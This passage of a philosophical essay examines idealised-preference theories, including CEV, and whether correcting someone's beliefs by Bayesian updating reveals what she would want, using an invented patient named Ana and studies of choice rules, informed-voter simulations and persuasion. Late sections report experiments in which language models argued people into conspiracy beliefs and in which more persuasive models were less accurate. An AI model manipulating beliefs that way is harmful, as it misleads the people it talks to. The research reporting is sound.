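Carlsmith gives a case in which vividness seems to do some good. Denny knows that $10,000 given to a malaria charity would be expected to save several lives, but he is inclined to spend it on a grand piano. If he pictured those lives more clearly, he would give the money away. His belief is already accurate, so Bayesian correction would not change his inclination to buy the piano. Many people will feel that the Denny who gives sees something that the Denny who buys the piano misses. But he could also picture thirty years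 of music very clearly, so someone has to decide how long he spends picturing each outcome.

None of this changes the calculation of Ana's odds, because the likelihood ratio is 1/6 whether she reads it in a table or sees it as a row of faces. Velleman's objection applies instead to the values in the simple model, because the modeller had to find out that she values refusing at 80 and being harmed at 0. If he asked her just after showing her the photograph, he may have got different numbers. He should ask in more than one way and report how much her answers vary.

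### Selves who know everything

More ambitious theories define a person's good by what she would want if she knew everything relevant. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* explains that starting from a person's desires is appealing partly because the standards for judging how well her life goes shouldn't be completely alien to her own ends. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the rest of the appeal as the ideal of a "birds-eye point of view", from which a person could see what each of her possible lives would be like and compare them.

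Rosati doubts that anybody could occupy this position. What a life is like depends on the character of the person who lives it, and nobody can be both timid and reckless, or both trusting and suspicious, at once. If Ana changed enough to know what every possible life is like, she might also become someone whose wishes the actual Ana has no reason to respect.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the whole approach is unworkable because a person can judge some lives only by living them, and living one may prevent her from finding out what another is like. If Ana has spent twenty years outside her community, for example, she can no longer find out what it is like to be a member who has never considered leaving.

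An idealised Ana could get round this by living each life in turn, losing her memory after each, and regaining all the memories at the end. crazy88's post on CEV sets out Sobel's objections to this amnesia model. Ana would have a particular outlook by the time the memories returned, and recalling a life of faith from that outlook may be very unlike living it. The experience might also drive her mad. A designer could insist on a version of Ana who stays sane, but anyone who could stay sane through this might be too unlike Ana to speak for her.

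Even without amnesia, the informed Ana's outlook will vary over time, so her advice on one day may contradict her advice on another, with no reason to treat either day's advice as authoritative. She might also compare the actual Ana's life with everything she has known and decide that the actual Ana would be better off dead. People sometimes imagine life after a severe brain injury this way, and they may misjudge it because they are comparing it with what they have now.

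Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that the limitations these theories remove help to shape our capacity to value things as we do. He compares this worry to an old complaint about Rawls, whose imaginary choosers know so little about themselves that critics found them too abstract to represent real people. The fully informed Ana knows too much rather than too little, but she may be just as remote from the real Ana.

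These objections don't apply to the correction to 1/15, because Ana can learn what the trial found without living anyone else's life. They do apply to the 0 she gives to being harmed, because she has never been harmed and may not know what it is like. People who have lived with the injury could tell her something about what it is like, although they have adapted to it and she hasn't.

### An adviser in place of a substitute

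Peter Railton's version of the theory separates the informed self more sharply from the actual self. In a definition that Loeb (1995) quotes next to Brandt's, Railton defines a person's good as what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and no errors of thought. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller with an upset stomach who craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

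Because the informed self considers the actual person's situation, it can take Ana's solidarity into account. An informed Ana might feel no wish to stand by people she knows to be mistaken. But she would know that the actual Ana does feel it, that her neighbours will keep refusing the medicine, and that they may shun her if she takes it. She could therefore advise Ana to refuse it, or to take it and keep quiet. Either way, she would treat the 15 points as a fact about the life Ana will lead. Railton's version also rules out correcting all the neighbours' beliefs, as one modeller did, because Ana's actual neighbours still hold their uncorrected beliefs.

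The advice is still only as good as the adviser's concern for Ana. If the information has made the adviser think loyalty is childish, she will advise accordingly. Sobel's worry about being better off dead is hardest to answer here, because Railton explicitly asks someone with a far richer view to assess a poorer life. Railton can reply that the adviser is to imagine being in the actual person's place, so that the advice matters to her. That gives her a motive to take care, but her values may still have changed.

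crazy88 offers CEV a different defence. Railton and the others want to define what is good for a person, so they need an answer for every case. CEV only has to help a machine estimate what is good for people, and an estimate can be useful without being exact. The post borrows an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different moments and along different paths, and let some of them vote and bargain as a parliament.

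The parliament can combine conflicting advice, and no member has to live every life or lose her memory. But according to the post, the worry about being better off dead still largely applies. No member could compare her own life with all the others, and if most of the possible paths drive the person mad, most members of a randomly selected parliament would be mad.

### People whose wants really will change

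People's wants also change outside models. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks how someone should decide when her values will be different by the time she lives with the result. Some of his cases fit the simple model. In one, Erik can pay £50 now for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety. If he values enjoyment throughout his life, his utilities stay the same, and he only has to be realistic about what he will enjoy.

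Cheragh's case is harder. She has a novel in mind that meets her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards won't change and she will wish she had written it. She can foresee this, so more information won't help her.

Aneri, another of his characters, has to choose between becoming a police officer and working in conservation. She values making her own decisions slightly less than conformity. The police job leaves almost no room for her own decisions, but she expects that it would make her value them less. Suppose the conservation job is worth 10 to her and wouldn't change her values, while the police job is worth 4 by her present values and 11 by those it would give her. Pettigrew's solution is a weighted average of what a person's different selves want. If *w* is the weight on her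 present values, the police job is worth

$$4w + 11(1-w) = 11 - 7w,$$

which is more than 10 only if *w* is less than 1/7.

The same sum works for Ana. If her present self gives solidarity 15 points and a reformed self would give it none, refusing is worth 65 + 15*w*. At a 0.30 chance of harm, refusing beats taking the medicine when *w* is more than 1/3. But if Aneri joins the police, she will become the officer who has to live with the job, whereas the reformed Ana may exist only in the modeller's calculation. The reformed Ana's claim on the decision seems much weaker if the actual Ana will never become her.

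### The order of the arguments

An early critic of CEV on the forum LessWrong suggested that one might be able to convince people of almost anything by choosing the order in which they hear the arguments. Even a person's mood when she hears an argument could affect which later ones she trusts. If so, what humanity would want after further thought may depend on accidents that nobody would consider relevant.

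Bayesian updating has no such problem when people learn things with certainty, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. Ana's odds of harm went from 3:7 to 1:14 after the trial report, then to 5:14 after her aunt's story about the sick neighbour. If she hears the story first, the odds go to 15:7 and then to 5:14. Actual people may well give more weight to whatever they heard last, but the model doesn't have to include that tendency.

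Wants need not follow any such rule. Suppose the wary Ana has seen two favourable reports, which leave her estimate of the chance of harm at 0.20, so taking the medicine is worth 80 points to her. Refusing is also worth 80, and for her too, 15 of those points come from solidarity. One argument, that her neighbours are mistaken, moves the solidarity points halfway from their current value to 0. Another, that the neighbours nursed her mother when nobody else would, moves those points halfway from their current value to 30.

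| Argument she hears first | Solidarity after the first | Solidarity after both | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are mistaken | 7.5 | 18.75 | 83.75 | Refuse |
| They nursed her mother | 22.5 | 11.25 | 76.25 | Take it |

Defenders of CEV reply that Ana would discount the effect once she knew about it. They argue that well-informed people know how the order of arguments affects them, and that most dislike having values that depend on it, so they would keep reflecting until their values didn't. This is plausible up to a point. If Ana saw both rows of the table, she would hardly insist that the order she happened to hear was the right one.

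It is less clear what she would do next. Averaging the two results gives 15 points, where she started, and leaves her indifferent. She might reflect further and reach a stable view, but that wouldn't prove she had escaped the effect. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Its readers afterwards believe that it opened their eyes, while an altruist who hears about it beforehand may consider it brainwashing, and both opinions can be stable.

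Another reply on LessWrong is that the machine should act only where the extrapolations agree. This is a better answer because it works even if the differences remain. In Ana's case, neither order of the arguments makes refusing worth more than 83.75. A third favourable report would lower her chance of harm to 0.04 and make taking the medicine worth 96, so she would want it whichever argument came first. Nobody knows how much agreement there would be on questions where people differ deeply.

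### Why idealise at all

In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked why idealised wants should matter. People ask someone with a good watch for the time because her answer is more likely to match the actual time. That reason depends on there being a correct time whatever she says. Brandt and Railton hold that a person's informed wants make things good for her, so they can't say that information helps her detect what was already good. Enoch doubts that they can explain why her informed wants should count for more than her actual ones.

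Murphy argues that theories of welfare should drop idealised information altogether, but the modeller can answer him when the correction concerns a plain fact. A man who drinks petrol because he thinks it is gin already wants gin. Ana already wants her health, and whether the medicine will damage it doesn't depend on what anyone wants. The modeller corrects her belief to help her get what she already wants. Even on Murphy's view, a friend could still tell the man what is in his glass.

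Carlsmith suspects that theories of idealised value get much of their appeal from cases like these. He imagines a robot whose programmers have written its goal in a particular slot. They could give it as much knowledge as they liked and then check that the goal was still there. People have no such slot, and their beliefs, habits and wants are tangled together. The idealisation is supposed to turn this tangle into a consistent set of values, so nobody can test it by checking whether it left those values unchanged.

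A being with full information would also be very strange. Carlsmith pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors and can't explain why to anyone with a smaller brain. The actual Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies, which the larger version tells him would be a terrible mistake. By definition, he would agree if he went through the same process, but that doesn't tell him whether to trust it.

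He looks in three places for something that would single out the right process:

- **The facts alone.** They can show Ana every consequence of breaking with her neighbours, but not how much simplicity, consistency or fellow feeling should count when her wants conflict.
- **Her actual preferences about how to reflect.** These may conflict too. They may also be mistaken, for example if she would like to settle all her values before she learns anything awkward.
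- **Her idealised preferences about how to reflect.** This is circular, and almost any process can pass. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips may say that the brainwashing was how she came to see the light.

Checking the result more thoroughly doesn't end the search. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years and approve each step, the person can always ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or why they didn't think for a billion years.

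Carlsmith allows that the different processes might converge, or at least agree on a good deal. For example, none of his plausible idealised selves wants to spend its life eating bricks, so he can safely call that a mistake. But he concludes only that people can make mistakes about how to get what they value, and that they can choose how far to defer to imaginary versions of themselves, none of which has authority over a person who hasn't granted it.

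This seems right to me for the ambitious theories, and a person with firm convictions has a further reason for caution.

Someone who hardly knows what she wants has little to lose by deferring to a long process of reflection. The devout Ana could lose what matters most to her. If different processes of reflection don't converge, she would have given it up for an arbitrary result.

### Plain facts and central beliefs

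Most of these objections concern ways of changing what Ana wants, so few of them apply to a modeller who changes only the probability she assigns to harm.

| Objection | Correcting a plain factual belief | Predicting what a transformed person would want |
|---|---|---|
| One fact has many representations, with different effects on desire | Affects only the measurement of her utilities | Applies in full, because vividness is part of the procedure |
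| Nobody can know all her possible lives from the inside | Matters only for outcomes she can't imagine well | Applies to any fully informed self |
| The informed self may despise the actual life | Doesn't arise | Applies, and Railton's version is the most exposed |
| The order of arguments changes the result | Doesn't arise if she learns the evidence for certain | Applies unless the different orders agree |
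| Informed wants have no special authority | Her own wants supply the reason for the correction | Has no agreed answer |
| Some wants depend on errors | Applies whenever the belief supports a want | Applies |

The last row is the exception, and Ana's 15 points show that it can apply even when a modeller thinks he is only correcting a fact. He can run the model with and without the points, and ask Ana about them if the answers differ.

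This works for a belief about a medicine because few of Ana's wants depend on it. Many more of the devout Ana's wants depend on her belief in God. When the atheist modeller lowered her probability of a command to 0.1%, he got about 93 for taking the medicine and 80 for refusing, but only by assuming that she would value everything else as before without her faith. She might value her congregation more once she stopped believing in God. If that added 15 points to refusing, refusing would score 95 and she would still refuse. She might instead lose all interest in the congregation. The arithmetic is as simple as it was for the original Ana, but the modeller is now guessing at the wants of someone who doesn't exist, and the nearest evidence he can get is how real people's wants change when they lose or gain a faith.

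## Testing the model on real people

Researchers can't randomly assign people to lose or gain a faith, so most of the relevant experiments concern gambles, public policy and conspiracy theories. They test a modeller's assumptions that people accept Bayesian updating as the standard for correcting their own beliefs, and that people who actually come to hold the corrected belief then want what the model predicted.

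Either claim can be true without the other. Ana might agree that trial reports should guide her, read one, lower her estimate of the chance of harm to 1/15, and still refuse the medicine for a reason the modeller missed. Or she might reject the standard and take the medicine anyway because her doctor frightened her.

### Whether people accept the rules of choice

In 1952 Maurice Allais put his paradox to Leonard Savage, whose answers violated expected utility theory. Savage pictured each gamble as a lottery with 100 tickets. In both of the paradox's problems, 89 tickets paid the same whichever gamble he picked, so he set them aside. The other 11 offered the same choice each time, between a sure $500,000 and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the sure prize, reversed one of his answers, and wrote that he had corrected an error. The rule he applied, that outcomes common to both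 options should make no difference, is called the sure-thing principle, and its counterpart for gambles with stated probabilities is called independence.

Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, tested whether other people would do as Savage did. They gave 29 people problems of this kind, then showed each person an argument against their choices. People who had broken the rule read Savage's argument, and people who had kept it read Allais's. When they chose again, breaking the rule was still the most common pattern. The gambles were imaginary and the sample was small, but for decades many economists took the result as evidence that people break the rule because they don't accept it.

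Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used real money and measured people's opinions of a rule separately from their behaviour. They recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and explained six rules using coloured circles to represent unknown gambles. Transitivity, for example, says that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. Participants could let each rule make a choice for them or make that choice themselves, and either decision could determine what they were paid. To catch people who would agree to anything, they also offered a reversed version of each rule, such as one that picks C over A. About 85% of participants accepted each genuine rule, and about 10% accepted each reversed one.

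Participants then chose among gambles that had led people to break these rules in earlier experiments. Accepting a rule evidently did little to help people follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it in 30% of cases, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could easily be chance.

Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed each participant every conflict between her gambles and the rules she had accepted. She could change the gambles, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict alone. In 468 conflicts, people changed their gambles to fit the rule 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13%, and left the conflict alone 37%.

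This method helps decide how to repair Ana's inconsistent prior, error rates and posterior, which the arguments for Bayesian updating left open. Nielsen and Rehbeck let the person choose the repair. They count a violation as a mistake only if she would give it up once she understood what the rule and her choices implied, so the test itself relies on a small idealised preference.

The overall figure of 47% hides large differences between the rules:

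| Rule | Conflicts with the rule | Gambles changed to fit it | Conflicts with the reversed rule | Gambles changed to fit that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an option you didn't choose should not change your choice | 63 | 78% | 42 | 14% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 41 | 66% | 22 | 0% |
| The same question should get the same answer | 52 | 79% | 7 | 43% |
| Replacing a part that two gambles share should not change your choice | 22 | 55% | 8 | 25% |
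| Mixing two gambles with the same third one should not change your choice (independence) | 96 | 34% | 29 | 24% |
| A better chance of winning more than any given amount should win | 194 | 29% | 16 | 44% |

The columns for the reversed rules matter because some people will adjust their gambles to fit any rule they have ticked. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time and gave each person equal weight, regardless of how many conflicts they had. People changed their gambles reliably more often for the genuine rule than for the reversed one for only two rules, transitivity and the rule about removing an option. Bayle and colleagues then tested the rule about removing an option on 451 new participants online and confirmed the original results, though the effects were smaller.

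For the rule about giving the same answer twice, the comparison includes only seven conflicts with the reversed version, too few to show much. The evidence on independence is better. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a further online experiment with 500 people, who changed their gambles in 31% of conflicts with independence and 31% of conflicts with its reverse. People who did worse on a test of whether they check tempting wrong answers were more likely to change their gambles than to drop independence (36% against 17%). People who did better were about as likely to do either (27% against 30%). If careful thinkers came to see independence as binding, one would expect the opposite pattern, although Nielsen and Rehbeck warn against reading much into the correlation.

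The experiment doesn't show that people reject independence. The last rule in the table is about as obvious as a rule of choice can be, and 90% of participants accepted it, yet they changed their gambles in only 29% of conflicts. Most of them probably didn't see the conflict, even with an explanation on the screen. Bayle and colleagues suggest that rules involving mixtures of gambles are harder to apply, which would explain both results.

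How an experimenter presents a rule may also matter. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes between experiments that introduce a rule in the abstract, before people make any choices, and experiments that confront people directly. Bayle and colleagues cite experiments of the second kind in which people kept violating independence after hearing Savage's argument, as they had in 1974.

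A modeller can therefore treat circular preferences as mistakes with some confidence that the people who hold them would agree. There is much less support for assuming independence, which every expected utility calculated for Ana relies on. If she gives extra weight to a guaranteed outcome, such as the one she gets by refusing, as people who choose in Allais's way seem to, she may refuse at 1/15 without holding a false belief or making what she would call a mistake.

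### Whether people think beliefs should follow evidence

Like Harsanyi's postulates, those six rules don't specify how much Ana should revise her beliefs when she reads a trial report, so her accepting them is no evidence that she accepts a rule for revising beliefs.

Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020), in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, asked 1,692 people in three studies how far they agreed with eight statements, such as that people should revise their beliefs in response to new information, or that certain beliefs are too important to abandon however good the case against them. People who gave more weight to evidence were, on average, more politically liberal and more accepting of science. They were also less likely to believe in God, the paranormal or conspiracy theories, and less attached to traditional moral values.

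If the people who already accept the standard tend to be secular, a modeller can't call it neutral on the grounds that everyone accepts it. But many believers also think their beliefs should depend on evidence, and a modeller could correct their religious beliefs by a standard they hold themselves. He would have to identify these believers individually, because he can't infer what a particular believer thinks from the fact that she is religious or that most people accept the standard.

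The statements also leave "evidence" undefined. The devout Ana could agree with every statement that favours revising beliefs while counting scripture and her experiences in prayer as evidence. The statements also leave out how much a belief should change. The Ana who distrusts trials lowers her estimate of the chance of harm from 0.30 to 0.25, so she too has revised her belief in response to new information.

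In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2021) asked people about cases where evidence and moral duty conflict, such as when the evidence suggests that a friend has committed a crime. In three studies, participants treated moral considerations as a legitimate reason to believe something that an impartial look at the evidence didn't support. They asked for less evidence for a morally good belief than for a morally risky one. Sometimes they also treated a belief's moral value as a justification in itself, and held that another person ought to believe something the evidence didn't favour.

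A Bayesian can accommodate the lower demand for evidence. Someone might think her friend is 70% likely to be guilty but refuse to call him guilty below 95%, because a false accusation would be a betrayal. Her loyalty raises the threshold for calling him guilty without changing the probability she assigns. Moral value as a separate justification is harder to accommodate. If she thinks loyalty should make her *more confident* of his innocence, a modeller who gives her the 70% is overruling her own view of how to form beliefs. He may still be right about the friend, but he can't claim that she already accepts his method.

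Bayes' rule itself has had less attention. Stanovich and West (1999) came close to testing it directly in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making and the Understanding/Acceptance Principle*. They gave people several standard reasoning problems, showed them arguments for and against the textbook answer, and let them try again. On several problems people moved towards the textbook answer, as one would expect if their first answers had been mistakes. The results were less clear for some problems about base rates, meaning how common something is before considering any specific evidence.

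A base rate corresponds to the 300 harmful medicines in every thousand, so those problems tested an essential step in Bayesian updating. People who ignore a base rate may not understand why it matters, or they may understand but doubt that it applies to the case in front of them, as Ana might doubt that a register of all new medicines is much use in judging hers. An experimenter who records only the final answer can't tell which explanation is correct.

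Many more experiments have measured whether people *follow* Bayes' rule. In one of them, Biswas and colleagues found that people updated their opinion of an AI system too slowly. Slow updating may matter little for predicting choices. If Ana moved her estimate only halfway from 0.30 to 1/15, it would be about 0.18. Taking the medicine would then be worth 82, so she would still take it. Updating too little would change her choice if the trial were weaker or if she valued refusing a little more.

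The same experiment shows how a finding of irrationality can depend on an assumption about priors. Participants worked with the system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Those who rated it ten points more accurate at the end of one task began the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues expected rational users to reset their beliefs for each new task. But the system was the same each time, and someone who thinks a system good at one task is somewhat more likely to be good at another should carry over part of her estimate. Whether three or four points is too many depends on how strongly she should expect the abilities to be correlated, which Bayes' rule doesn't determine.

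Nielsen and Rehbeck note that their method would work for most decision procedures, and an experimenter could adapt it to Bayes' rule as follows.

1. Explain the rule by counting cases, as with the 45 harmful medicines among 675 favourable reports. Let each participant choose between having the rule make an estimate for her and making it herself. Offer a reversed rule as well, which moves estimates away from the evidence.
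2. Ask for her prior, her opinion of how often harmful and safe medicines get favourable reports, and her estimate after a favourable report.
3. Show her any conflict. Let her change the prior, the error rates or the final estimate, or reject the rule.

A modeller most needs to know how she repairs her answers at the last step. If she changes her final estimate from 0.25 to 1/15, he has her permission to correct it. If she says she never believed the published error rates, 0.25 was not a mistake given what she believed, and he should argue with her about drug trials instead.

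### Simulating an informed public

Suppose a modeller has this permission and predicts that an informed Ana would want the medicine. The modeller could test this prediction by finding people who resemble Ana but know more. Political scientists have done something similar for whole electorates.

Larry Bartels (1996), in *Uninformed Votes*, used surveys from the six American presidential elections between 1972 and 1992, in which interviewers had also rated how well informed each respondent seemed. In outline, the method fits an equation like this one:

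$$P(\text{support}) = F\big(a + b \cdot x + K\,(c + d \cdot x)\big)$$

Here *x* is a person's background characteristics, such as age, sex, race and income. *K* is her level of information, from 0 for none to 1 for the highest, and *F* is a curve that turns any number into a probability. The terms *a* and *b* describe how people of each background vote when they know very little, and *c* and *d* describe how that changes with information. Because of *d*, information can move the votes of a rich man and a poor woman in opposite directions. After estimating these terms, the researcher sets *K* to 1 for everybody, keeps their backgrounds as they are, and adds up the results.

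An invented survey of 1,000 patients illustrates this. Each patient lives in the country or in town, and some have read about drug trials.

| | Haven't read about trials | Have read about trials |
|---|---|---|
| Country patients | 300, of whom 30% take the medicine | 100, of whom 50% take it |
| Town patients | 200, of whom 60% take it | 400, of whom 80% take it |

Overall, 58% of the patients take the medicine. Among informed patients, those who have read about trials, the figure is 74%, but most of them live in town, where people take medicines more readily anyway. The simulation therefore applies the informed country patients' rate of 50% to all 400 country patients, and the informed town patients' rate of 80% to all 600 town patients. This gives an estimate that 68% of a fully informed population would take the medicine.

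Bartels found that a voter's actual probability of supporting a candidate differed from the simulated one by about ten percentage points on average. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with the simulated voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), Scott Althaus applied the approach to policy opinions and found that simulated opinion often differed from actual opinion by several points, sometimes enough to change which side had the majority.

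These are idealised preference models that people have actually run, and they need very little information about any one person. But they assume that uninformed country patients would come to resemble informed ones if they read about trials, which may be false. Suppose that reading has no effect, and that country patients take the medicine 60% of the time if they trust doctors and 20% of the time if they don't. If trusting patients are also more inclined to read, and make up three quarters of readers and one quarter of non-readers, then 50% of readers and 30% of non-readers take the medicine, as in the table. In the simulation, information would appear to raise the share of country patients taking the medicine from 35% to 50%, even though giving all of them a trial report would change nothing.

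Adding a measure of trust to *x* would fix this example, but a researcher can control only for what the survey recorded. Well-informed people also differ from other people in their interest in politics, their education and the people they spend time with. Some of them learned the facts because they already held strong opinions. They may also have picked up their party's position along with the facts, in which case the simulation measures the effect of party loyalty as well as knowledge. It is also unclear whether general political knowledge, such as who holds which office, indicates that someone knows the facts that matter to a particular decision.

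The choice of *x* can also decide a dispute between worldviews before any calculation begins. If a modeller includes church membership in *x*, he compares the devout Ana with well-informed members of her own church, most of whom presumably refuse blood products. If he leaves it out, he compares her with well-informed people of her age and income, most of whom don't belong to her church, and the simulation in effect replaces her religion with theirs. Both versions set *K* to 1, and both could be called "what she would want if fully informed". A modeller who uses the second version needs a reason to assume that information would remove her faith, and the equation doesn't provide one.

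### Giving people the facts

Experiments avoid these confounds by giving information to people chosen at random. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven survey experiments carried out over eleven years. Americans tend to overestimate the share of immigrants in their country, and those who give higher estimates also tend to be more hostile to immigration. Respondents who were told the correct figure lowered their estimates, but their attitudes to immigration hardly changed.

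A correction may be too small to change one person's choice, as a weak trial was for Ana, but this explanation is less plausible for thousands of people. If the number of immigrants mattered much to people's opinions, some respondents should have been close enough to changing their minds for a correction to change them. It is more likely that most people who want less immigration want it for other reasons. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin suggest that hostility may even cause people to overestimate the number of immigrants, rather than result from the overestimate.

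A modeller who knew only that people with accurate beliefs tend to be friendlier to immigration would have wrongly predicted that correcting everyone's beliefs would make everyone friendlier. The respondents updated on the figure much as he would have hoped. His mistake would have been to assume that their false belief was a reason for what they wanted.

Learning a fact does sometimes change which policies people support. Martin Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, told some respondents that crime had been falling, or that foreign aid takes up only a tiny share of the American budget. Those respondents were less inclined than others to support more spending on prisons, or cuts to foreign aid. These facts bear directly on the reasons for the policies. Someone who wants to cut foreign aid to save money has less reason to do so when she learns there is little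 money to save. Learning that there are fewer foreigners than she thought doesn't similarly weaken the reason of someone who objects to a foreign culture.

People may need more than a sentence of information before their opinions move. In a deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, a representative sample of citizens receives balanced briefing papers, discusses the issues in small moderated groups, and questions experts. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one in which more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend together in 2019 discussing five subjects, including immigration, while a control group answered the same questions without attending. The participants' opinions changed a great deal. For example, support among Republicans for making undocumented immigrants leave before they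 could apply to return legally fell by about half.

So the question of what people would want if they were better informed about immigration has at least two answers. Seeing a corrected statistic changes what they want only a little, while a weekend of discussion changes it a lot. The deliberative poll doesn't show which part of the weekend made the difference. Participants learned facts, but they also heard arguments, met people unlike themselves, and may have felt some pressure to seem reasonable. The control group only rules out events in the news as the cause.

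A modeller who corrects beliefs by Bayesian updating is predicting how the facts alone would change what people want. A deliberative poll with a different result doesn't prove that prediction wrong, because the poll also reflects the effects of open deliberation. But if the modeller tells the public that the model's result is what they would want "on reflection", the poll is the more relevant test.

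### Changing minds in conversation

People hold the same belief for different reasons, but a statistic gives every reader the same evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to respond to each person's own reasons. Their 2,190 American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. In the main condition, the model then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, while control participants talked with it about an unrelated topic.

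Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, so a typical person who began at 80 on a 100-point scale would end at 64. The effect was still there two months later, and it appeared even among people who said the theory was important to their identity. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% of them true and the rest misleading. The conversations did not reduce belief in conspiracies that had really happened.

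That result is encouraging for anyone who wants to correct beliefs with evidence, since many psychologists had thought that people believe conspiracy theories to meet emotional needs and that facts hardly change these beliefs. It also suggests a way to test the suspicious Ana. A model could ask why she takes favourable reports as a sign of harm and respond to her reason, instead of giving her another favourable report.

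Researchers have since looked for the cause of the effect. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the model's instructions and found that the effect depended largely on whether the model could present counterevidence. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues found that the conversations worked whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert, so special trust in machines doesn't seem to explain the effect.

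In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, instructed to argue either for or against it. More troublingly, the model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and a later corrective conversation undid the false beliefs. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a study of 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the methods that made the models more persuasive on political issues also tended to make them less accurate. All these experiments used models that have since been overtaken, so the effect sizes may be out of date.

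Under Bayes' rule, being persuaded is not enough to justify changing a belief. Suppose a model can talk 60% of people out of a theory whether it is true or false. Someone who knows only that a conversation changed her mind then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and should go back to what she thought before. Now suppose the model may use only accurate evidence, and talks 60% of people out of false theories but only 15% out of true ones. The likelihood ratio is 4, so if she started at even odds, she should now be 80% sure that the theory is false. She may have had the same experience in both conditions, but in the second she would have been less likely to change her mind if the theory had been true.

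In practice she knows more than that she changed her mind. She has also heard particular claims, and those she can check count as evidence in the usual way. But a persuader can mislead with true statements by leaving others out, just as the manufacturer could publish one favourable trial out of six. She would need to know how the model selected the claims as well as whether each one was accurate.

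A modeller who uses conversations to find out what Ana would believe should therefore test the same procedure on some claims known to be true and some known to be false. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's check on real conspiracies is a small version of this test. The modeller could run it for medicines, using old drugs whose risks doctors now understand well, but not for the existence of God, because no set of religious questions has answers that both believers and atheists accept. If a conversation with an AI leads the devout Ana to give up her faith, or leads an atheist to adopt it, the change shows that the conversation was persuasive, but gives neither side a reason to say that the new belief is better supported.

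### What to measure before trusting a prediction

The experiments suggest how to test a model of what patients like Ana would want. The modeller first writes down a prediction for each patient. He gives the trial report to half of them, chosen at random, and gives the rest a leaflet of the same length on another subject. Before and after they read, he records each patient's estimate of the chance of harm, how much she trusts the trial, and whether she would take the medicine. He asks again some weeks later, since an answer given to please an experimenter may not last.

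Measuring the belief as well as the choice helps him find out where a prediction went wrong:

| Chance of harm after reading | Choice | What the modeller should suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1/15 | As predicted | Nothing yet |
| Close to 1/15 | Not as predicted | Her utilities are wrong, the belief supported other wants, or she doesn't maximise expected utility |
| Close to 0.30 | Not as predicted | She didn't take in the report, or doesn't accept the error rates |
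| Close to 0.30 | As predicted | The model was right for the wrong reason |

He also needs to find out whether the patients accept Bayesian updating as the standard for correcting their beliefs. Preferably, he would let them resolve inconsistencies in their own beliefs, since agreeing that "beliefs should follow evidence" commits them to very little.

The questions can change the answers. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research in which people valued an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no firm preference beforehand. People also favour a treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the probabilities are the same. If the modeller asks Ana what she would want if the chance of harm were 1/15 and then gives her the report, her first answer may influence her second. He can instead put the hypothetical question to one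 randomly chosen group and give the report to another, varying the wording within each. Then no one's first answer can affect a second, but comparing groups won't show him whether a particular patient can foresee her own reaction. For that, he has to ask the same people twice and compare them with others he asked only once. Varying the wording would also show whether Velleman's worry about different ways of presenting a fact matters in practice.

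Agreement between totals isn't enough either. Suppose the model predicts that 120 of 200 patients who read the report will take the medicine, and exactly 120 do. If its predictions for individuals were unrelated to their actual choices, it would correctly predict 104 of the 200 choices on average. So a model that gets the clinic's total exactly right could be little better than a coin toss at predicting Ana's choice. Someone who claims to know what *she* would want has to report how often the model is right about individuals, and how much better it does than a simple guess such as "everyone will keep their present choice".

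A model that predicts how patients respond to trial reports may still fail for beliefs on which many other wants depend. To test its prediction of what the devout Ana would want without her faith, the modeller would need records of what members of her church wanted while they believed and what they wanted after some of them left. People who leave a church probably differed from the others before they stopped believing, so he would also have to allow for that difference.

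## Combining people whose beliefs still differ

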